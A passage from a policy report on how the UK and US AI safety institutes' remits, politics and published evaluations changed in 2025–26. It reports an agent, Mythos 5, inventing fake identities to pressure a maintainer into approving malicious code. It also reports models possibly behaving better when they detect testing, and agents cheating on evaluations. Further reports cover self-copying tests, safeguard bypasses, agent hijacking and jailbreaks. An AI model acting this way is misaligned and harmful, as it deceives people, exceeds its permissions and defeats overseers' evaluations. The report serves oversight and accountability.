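Kyle was inconsistent about whether the new name changed the institute's work. In the February announcement he said that the work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". In a written statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on".

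These statements are compatible only if the institute had never done much about bias. That may be close to the truth, since most of its early effort went into cyberattacks, weapons and safeguards. But a February 2024 account of its early work covered biased outputs as well as misuse, and the government had promised work on bias. Kyle withdrew that promise, even if he ended little testing.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, also objected. Kyle replied that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. The critics had a point, because neither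 programme, as he described it, involves testing an unreleased frontier model for discrimination, and UK AISI had the access and staff to do that.

Still, Kyle was setting an agenda, not suppressing a result. He gave the instruction publicly, explained it to the committee that scrutinises him, and ruled out all studies of bias, whether their findings would be reassuring or damning. Nobody has produced evidence that a damaging finding on bias was awaiting publication.

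Kyle's reference to free speech is odd, because the institute's founding paper had not listed it as a subject to study. He may have had an American audience in mind. JD Vance spoke at the same conference that day and accused European governments, including Britain's, of restricting free speech. Britain had also just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. If Kyle wanted good relations with Washington, he had reason to show that his AI testers were not policing opinions. But the timing is the only evidence for this, and the reason Kyle gave was that the public expected such a body to work on serious security risks.

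Kyle's letter and statement both cite the first International AI Safety Report on the possibility that danger could come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. He kept this risk in, although the Trump administration might have been expected to find it the most far-fetched. He also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and it has since tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart.

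### What the institute has published since

In December 2025, ten months after the renaming, the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pooled two years of test results. Keir Starmer's government was then courting American AI companies and promoting AI as a source of growth. The results were not soothing:

- Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks normally needing more than ten years' experience.
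- The length of cyber task that a model could finish alone, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling roughly every eight months.
- Models gave better advice than PhD-level experts on fixing laboratory experiments that had gone wrong.
- In simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.
- Testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined.

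The institute also reported good news. Experts needed ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The institute also did not expect models to succeed at copying themselves in real conditions. Reassuring findings like these do not suggest pressure, because the institute published them alongside the alarming ones and with numbers that a company or another institute could dispute.

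In April 2026 the institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles in a set of separate security puzzles. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from a first foothold to full control, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

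The institute cautioned that its simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not prove that the model could break into a well-guarded company. This caveat describes a real limit of the test, and the report would have been worse without it, though someone looking for softened findings might count it as one. The institute has continued this work, and in late 2026 it published a report on another simulated environment, or cyber range, called "Zero Energy".

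Some social research continued too. Researchers at the institute led *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), a study in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with 19 language models. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. The institute also studied whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, and surveyed the public about emotional reliance on chatbots. A third of the British respondents had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

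| Subject | Place in the 2023 plans | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Central | Central, with more published results |
| Weak safeguards | Included | Continued; testers got past every system's safeguards |
| Loss of control | Included | Continued, with tests of self-copying and research on control |
| Manipulation | Included, as damage to society | Continued, as research on persuasion |
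| Emotional reliance on AI | Not prominent | Studied |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not prominent | Given a new team with the Home Office |
| Bias and discrimination | Included, as damage to society | Dropped as a focus |

Of the subjects in the table, ministers removed only bias. The persuasion research helps test Kyle's motives, because political persuasion by machines is close to the arguments about misinformation and free speech that he seemed anxious to avoid. The institute studied it anyway and published the results. It could present persuasion as a threat to national security, which is harder to do with a chatbot that gives women worse career advice than men. The change of name may therefore have led the institute to favour studying social harms that an enemy could exploit over those that arise in ordinary use.

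### A report on the institute's own mistakes

The August 2026 report on unauthorised actions by AI agents was embarrassing for the institute as well as for Anthropic and OpenAI. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), staff then reviewed 122 runs of one cyber challenge and found ten in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. In one run, Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

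The institute published its first account a week after the discovery. It admitted that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters for cyber misuse, and that these choices had "to some degree" made the behaviour possible. It could have tried to protect its reputation by blaming the models alone.

The institute published a second report on 23 October, and Anthropic released its own assessment alongside it, calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have detected that they were being tested, in which case the improvement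 might not last outside the laboratory. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the first explanation, and the institute let the disagreement become public.

### When ministers like an alarming result

Ministers used the Mythos Preview findings to warn businesses and did not try to play them down. On 15 April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats*. They warned that AI was becoming able to do work that had once required rare expertise. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, they repeated the institute's judgement that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Tom Quinn of the technology site Digit reported that they also cited institute tests in which AI's cyber abilities were doubling every four months. The December figure had been eight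 months.

Two weeks later Kendall told reporters that the evaluation had made other countries eager to learn from the institute. She planned to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute's finding that an American model was dangerous had helped Britain's diplomacy.

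This makes the cyber results weaker evidence of independence than they appear. Ministers want a security institute to find security threats, and its warnings help to justify its budget, so it may be under pressure to exaggerate cyber risks rather than soften them. There is little sign that UK AISI exaggerated the risks of Mythos Preview, since it included a caveat about the missing defenders and Anthropic itself thought the model too dangerous for general release. A better test of independence is whether the institute publishes results that the government would prefer not to discuss. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* partly passes that test, because it covered loss of control when ministers mostly wanted to talk about growth.

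### Close to the prime minister

UK AISI has been close to politics from the start. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Henry de Zoete, now one of its directors, had been Sunak's adviser on AI. Jade Leung advised Starmer and then Burnham while working at the institute. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office, and became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

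An official with both jobs can take a worrying result straight to the prime minister without going through a department. But she also knows which results the prime minister will find inconvenient, and staff may hesitate to bring her one that undermines a policy she helped to write. No public evidence shows that this happened under Leung, who told reporters while advising Starmer that what kept her up at night was how fast AI moves compared with governments. However, no rule protects the institute if someone less candid holds both jobs.

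The abolition of the institute's parent department made it harder to tell who the institute answered to. In September 2026 the MPs on Onwurah's committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at both the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department. Burnham had meanwhile given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table, which brought AI policy closer to the centre of government.

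Former advisers can also bring companies and government closer together. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. (This ARIA is unrelated to the NIST testing programme.) The case shows how small a group of people moves between Downing Street, public research bodies and the companies UK AISI tests, but it is not evidence about the institute's findings, because Clifford did not run it.

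*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. The institute keeps Britain in touch with companies that build models the country does not, but those companies can end the arrangement when they like.

### Why the new models did not arrive

In September 2026 Anthropic refused to give the institute access to Mythos 5.1, the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Earlier in the year, the American government had stopped Anthropic from releasing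 its latest models to foreign nationals, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Washington's restrictions may therefore explain the refusal better than resentment over the institute's report on Mythos 5 does.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had come out on 22 September, the day Burnham met Trump at the United Nations. The stated aim was to secure American computer systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

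That reason is plausible for models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because a government that learns of the flaws first can repair its own systems before others find out. But it doesn't explain why Britain, a close intelligence ally, had to wait when the models were already on sale. Mythos 5 was also not the only exception to the supposed policy. A British government spokesperson quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month.

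The British government was careful in public. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked in the Commons about the withheld Anthropic model, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also help to reduce them, but he did not criticise the company. His government's spokesperson said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with industry, including Anthropic. Ministers depend on companies to grant access voluntarily, and a public quarrel could have put that access at risk.

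On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already withdrawn its request, so companies could again share models with the institute before release. Reuters relayed the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but had no immediate comment from the White House or either company. Nobody gave a reason for the reversal. It came two days after Trump's AI task force told developers to report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters read it as a sign that the administration was becoming more open to international work on AI safety.

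Denying testers access to a model does not fit any of the six routes of pressure, because there is no finding to rewrite or withhold and the institute's remit stays the same. It may be the most effective method available to a foreign government, because it requires no influence over British officials. But the institute showed no sign of growing more cautious while its access was in doubt. It published its unflattering finding about GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico's story, while the dispute was unresolved, and its second report on Mythos 5 in October.

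### The letter to Burnham

In a four-page letter to the prime minister dated 29 November 2026, the institute's directors warned of something larger than cyberattacks. Burnham asked them to publish it the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with little or no human involvement. AI companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones. The directors wrote that this trend was accelerating and that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months".

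Their central conclusion, which Burnham read to a committee of senior MPs, was that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee and control them, potentially causing serious harm. They believed this but said they "remain highly uncertain". They were firmer that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and they knew of "no reliable evidence" that these would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

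The letter is expert judgement, so it deserves less weight than the measurements in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The directors were forecasting how quickly companies would automate their own research and whether methods of control would keep up, which no experiment can settle in advance. But the warning about safety techniques rests partly on the institute's measurements, including its success in getting past the safeguards of every system in the 2025 report.

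Burnham's office made the warning sound more certain than the directors had, which is the opposite of what someone worried about political softening would expect. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", but omits the directors' phrase about being highly uncertain. He was not hiding the phrase, since he had given it to MPs in full.

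Burnham had reasons to welcome the letter. He wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The compact would be based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. A recent cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions department offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers. The Budget had added £500 million to a package that included frontier AI testing and cyber defence. He also asked the institute to publish details of proposed international standards and offered its expertise to other countries.

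If the institute's new role includes helping to write the standards that a prime minister is promoting abroad, its staff may find it awkward to report later that the standards do not work. The letter does not show how they would handle that, because on 30 November their conclusion was consistent with the prime minister's plans.

### Softer findings or fewer questions

The British case suggests that a change of name does not by itself lead to softer findings. After the renaming, the institute reported that dangerous abilities were growing quickly, criticised models from the companies it relied on, and published its own errors. It also kept studying loss of control, the subject that critics of "hand-wringing about safety" might most have wanted it to drop. No published evidence shows a minister or an adviser changing a result.

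Two earlier cautions apply here too: rapid progress in AI could mask some softening, and many of the institute's test results are unpublished.

The record supports the critics of the renaming on bias. The institute was no longer expected to report on discrimination, so ministers did not have to ask anyone to tone down such a report. Its later publications contain a great deal about whether a model can break into a company's network and very little about whether it treats job applicants fairly. Kyle was open about this choice, and a later minister could reverse it, but it would be hard to make up for the bias tests not run on models released in the meantime.

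## The US AI Safety Institute's new name and remit

British ministers removed one subject from their institute's remit and kept most of the rest. The American institute faced much more disruption in the first half of 2025. Its director left, its staff expected mass dismissals, and the Commerce Department gave it a new name and a new list of tasks.

### Repeal, resignation and job cuts

Before the 2024 election, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's AI order. In its platform, quoted by The National, the party said the order imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI. The party promised development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" instead. Trump repealed the order soon after he returned to office in January 2025. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that the repeal did not abolish the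 institute.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced in early February that she was leaving. She wrote in a farewell post that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, so neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head when Howard Lutnick took over as commerce secretary later in February.

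On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar total that day but reported that officials had not settled the final number. The plan targeted probationary employees, who are usually in their first year of a government job. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new, and so were many of the people distributing subsidies to chipmakers under the CHIPS Act of 2022. The plan would have hit both groups hard even if the administration had not considered AI safety at all.

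On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number in the plan. Axios (2025) and Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) both gave the figure of 73, but neither counted the institute's losses separately. Axios reported that 42 of the 73 worked in the CHIPS offices, which leaves 31 for the rest of NIST, and that no technical staff were dismissed. If that is right, the institute lost at most 31 people that day, probably far fewer, and none of them tested models.

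More than 31 institute staff may have lost their jobs. Route Fifty described the 42 as people hired under the CHIPS Act, which had let NIST recruit specialists in several fields, so some of them may have worked outside the CHIPS offices. The 73 also excludes anyone who resigned. The number is therefore unknown, but the reports of a gutted institute described a plan that NIST mostly did not carry out.

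For about two weeks, the institute's staff had good reason to think they would lose their jobs. That may have made them more cautious, but no published account identifies a report that changed as a result.

### New instructions for outside partners

In March NIST also rewrote its agreement with the institute's consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, which helped develop testing methods. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED story, reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST also dropped work on tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing the origin of content. It told members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and one group to build testing tools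 "to expand America's global AI position".

The technical agreement's phrase "human flourishing" had already appeared in the Republican platform. One researcher who had worked with the institute asked, "What does it even mean for humans to flourish?" The agreement also echoed an executive order from that January, in which Trump had called for AI free from "ideological bias."

Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit in the consortium, told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". She said she was not surprised that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". Her remarks leave open whether the White House dictated the wording or NIST's managers chose wording they hoped would save the institute. WIRED could not establish whether Trump's AI adviser David Sacks or anyone else in the White House took part.

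The agreement applied to the institute's partners, not its own staff, and WIRED reported that it was unclear how much research it would change. Deleting the phrases may have made little difference, since a researcher can test a safeguard without using the word "safety", but deleting the work on labelling was a more definite loss.

### The old and new lists of tasks

In June 2025 Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists the center's six tasks. The nearest earlier equivalent is the strategic vision of May 2024, which the department summarised in two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The table compares Lutnick's tasks with that vision and with the institute's work under Biden as WIRED and Meyer described it.

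| Subject | Under Biden | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Included | Kept, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Models that become deceptive and dangerous as they advance | Included | Not mentioned, except for covert behaviour in adversaries' systems |
| Fairness and responsible AI | Among the skills expected of partners | Not mentioned |
| Labelling and tracing AI-generated content | Among the partners' tasks | Not mentioned |
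| Voluntary work with developers | Included | Kept, with CAISI as industry's main contact in government |
| Foreign AI systems | Not prominent | Assess their abilities and adoption; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Rules in other countries | Write them with partners who uphold "human rights, safety, and trust" | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
| Technical standards | Guidelines for safe AI | Voluntary standards for industry, and "US dominance" of international ones |

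The word "demonstrable" could matter a great deal, depending on who interprets it. UK AISI found that models were getting better at the skills they would need to copy themselves, but it did not show a model escaping in the real world. An American tester could argue that such a result shows a demonstrable risk, and a superior who wanted the subject dropped could disagree. Lutnick introduces his three examples with "such as", so other risks can also qualify. CAISI's staff have read the list fairly broadly, and their research blog has a post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

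The international tasks require CAISI to protect American companies from other countries' AI rules. Biden's Commerce Department also wanted to shape the world's AI rules, but it did not ask its testers to do this. CAISI has to find faults in American models while helping American technology succeed abroad. If its staff reported that a leading American model was easy to misuse, a foreign regulator could cite the report to justify the kind of rule that CAISI is supposed to resist.

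The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more work with American developers. According to Brookings, the plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to identify and manage the risks of their AI systems.

This order was the closest the administration came in 2025 to rewriting NIST's AI work. A new remit affects future research, but in this case politicians told a scientific agency to delete subjects from a document it had already published. The framework is guidance and contains no test results, so the order didn't change any findings about a model. But a company that follows the revised guidance may never ask whether its product spreads falsehoods.

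### The consortium and "Super Intelligence"

The partner consortium kept "safety" in its name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium. Its remit is now to focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and to promote the use of American AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* attributed the change to the Action Plan. It also noted that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, which makes it hard to tell what the new 2025 partner agreement changed in practice.

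One of the consortium's six new task groups is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. It will work with IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. So ten months after the Action Plan, NIST was still willing to name bias and misinformation in public, at least in work meant to protect intelligence analysts.

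NIST also announced that it was "restarting" a group on chemical and biological security. The partners' work on these dangers had evidently stopped at some point, even though Lutnick had kept them at the centre of CAISI's remit.

CAISI changed its name again after Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026. He told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in everything except legal texts, and has called people who use the old term "the enemy". In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), Giella found that officials had mostly complied but that some departments' websites still used both terms.

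The centre was using the name CAISSI by 12 October, when the name appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's website lists the centre's tasks in almost the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The new term could still confuse people who read the centre's findings. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Trump's order gives it the existing legal meaning of artificial intelligence. That definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so it would include a program that recommends films. CAISSI has since issued draft guidance on "SI-Driven Uplift", meaning how much a model helps someone carry out a task.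 The change of term doesn't soften such work, and may make ordinary results sound more alarming than they are. CAISSI's staff will also need another term for a system that does surpass human minds, if one arrives.

### The administration's case

Lutnick justified the 2025 changes by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not identify a standard or give an example of censorship.

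If Lutnick meant the institute, his charge of regulation is weak, because the institute could not compel anyone. At his confirmation hearing, he had praised NIST's scientists and asked for a "light-touch model" of AI standards, like the one NIST used for cybersecurity. But a company could reasonably worry that the institute's voluntary guidelines would become hard to refuse, as can happen when agencies write a standard into their contracts or customers come to expect it.

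The charge of censorship dates back to at least 2024, when the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report on what it saw as a federal attempt to control AI and suppress free speech. Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal organisation, cited the report in March 2025 when it asked NIST for the institute's records. The request covered every message between institute staff and consortium members that contained terms such as "misinformation", "disinformation" or "harmful bias".

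The conservative objection applies even if everyone at NIST acted in good faith. Americans disagree, often along party lines, about which claims are misinformation and which kinds of bias are harmful, so an agency that writes tests for them has to take a side. Companies that want a good relationship with the government will then train their models to pass, and millions of people will get answers that officials helped shape without any vote in Congress.

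This is a serious argument against having a government agency judge political claims, but a much less convincing one against all work on bias. Staff of any political view can measure whether a model offers different loan terms to two people with identical finances but different names. Alliance Defending Freedom's letter, which was a request for evidence, also contains no example of institute staff asking a company to suppress an opinion.

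The administration's own policy is open to the same objection. Trump decided what counts as "ideological bias" in July 2025, when he barred federal agencies from buying chatbots that display it. According to Michigan Public (2025), his order named diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism", all of which American conservatives associate with the left. But bias can also favor the right. WIRED cited a 2021 study in which Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning views. Testing chatbots for bias in both directions would address the conservative complaint better than listing forbidden ideas.

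In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, an early MLex article on the problem, Whitford (2025) wrote that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, and asked how it might affect how NIST evaluates powerful systems.

### The critics and the continued testing

In February 2025 many critics expected the institute to disappear. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that the government would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the planned cuts "a gift to China".

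In a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation after the June renaming, Carson welcomed CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities and on the risks of both domestic and foreign models. He also urged lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority. Because he had criticised the administration only months before, his approval is better evidence of continuity than Lutnick's description of the new centre.

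The public record mostly supports him on security. NIST's list of the centre's work since the renaming includes papers on the statistics of model evaluation and on monitoring systems after release, an agreement to support testing when the government buys AI, and guidance on handling incidents during training. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change in the administration's approach. Elon Musk's xAI had not joined the other big AI companies in agreeing to work with the institute under Biden, so CAISI gained access to a developer that its predecessor had lacked.

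The centre also continued to work on chemical risks. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was Scale's first benchmark made with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, however, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

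Critics worried about fairness have had less reassurance. In March 2025, an anonymous researcher at one of the institute's partners told WIRED that the new priorities could allow algorithms to discriminate based on income or other characteristics. Nothing on NIST's list since the renaming appears to test for such discrimination. This part of the government therefore does not seem to be checking for it, though the list can't show whether AI products have become less fair.

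### How a remit can change findings

Suppose a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, offers some borrowers worse loans because of their names, and misleads its operators about what it is doing. Testers who followed the 2024 priorities might have reported all three faults, while those who followed a strict reading of the 2025 list would report the first and could leave out the other two. Both groups would have reported honestly, and nobody would have edited their findings, but someone who compared the reports could easily conclude that the model had improved.

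Readers can guard against this by first checking which tests the staff ran, then looking at the results. A missing section on discrimination is easier to notice than a sentence an official deleted from a draft. But readers need a full list of the tests, which a short public summary may not include.

Testing for discrimination or faked content takes methods, data and people who know how to use them, and partners have little reason to keep any of these once NIST stops asking for them. If a later commerce secretary restored fairness to the remit, the staff might therefore need months before they could say anything useful about it.

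A remit can also affect findings on the subjects it still covers. Evaluators make judgement calls, such as how long to keep attacking a safeguard or whether a borderline result belongs in the summary. Staff who are supposed to support American dominance have a reason to make those calls in favour of American companies, even if nobody asks them to. This incentive is strongest when they compare American models with those of a rival country, and most of the models named on NIST's list since the renaming are Chinese.

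## US government evaluations of Chinese AI models

CAISI has published six evaluations of Chinese models. As far as the public record shows, it has not published a full report on an American model since it was renamed in June 2025. Readers can therefore learn much more about the weaknesses of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap models became popular worldwide in early 2025, than about the weaknesses of models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

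### What the institute has published, by model

The table draws on NIST's list of the institute's publications and on the notices for individual models.

| Published | Name at the time | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US AISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), with UK AISI | Anthropic, US |
| December 2024 | US AISI | o1, with UK AISI | OpenAI, US |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China |
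| 12 December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
| 17 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
| 23 July 2026 | CAISI | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Moonshot AI, China |
| Between late August and 30 October 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China |

NIST's list leaves out the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, although NIST published it on its own website. A report on an American model could also be missing, but a company whose model had done well would probably have advertised the result. By May 2026, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's public reports covered only seven models.

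The reports on Chinese models also include American models for comparison. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on this test and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The American model's result is alarming, but CAISI published it as evidence that the Chinese model lagged behind.

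The imbalance has some innocent causes. All the Chinese models in the table are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. CAISI doesn't need the developer's consent to test such a model, and it has no trade secrets to protect when it publishes. The AI Action Plan also told CAISI to study Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. But US AISI published reports on two American models it had tested under voluntary agreements, and UK AISI has continued to publish such reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises one example, UK AISI's cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So confidentiality cannot fully explain why CAISI has published no reports on American models.

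### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, including public benchmarks and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

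The scores below are percentages of tasks solved. They come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which compares the new model with the earlier ones. V3.1 was the best of the three DeepSeek models.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
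| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 82.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, by more than 25 points in cyber but by less than one point in general knowledge. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight. It beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six.

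The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model does something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

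For the censorship test, CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site. It found that DeepSeek's answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims four times as often as the American models' answers did.

In NIST's announcement, Lutnick summarized the results as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", which is fair for cyber and security but not for science or mathematics. He added that the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company and none from developers in friendly countries, such as France's Mistral, so the evaluation could not show anything about foreign AI in general.

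The staff's conclusions were more careful than Lutnick's: they wrote that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Their technical report also acknowledged limits to their cost comparison, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The stronger message spread more widely, and appears in the title of Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Lutnick could create this difference in tone without anyone altering a finding, by placing a stronger claim above the staff's conclusions.

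### Weak points in the comparison

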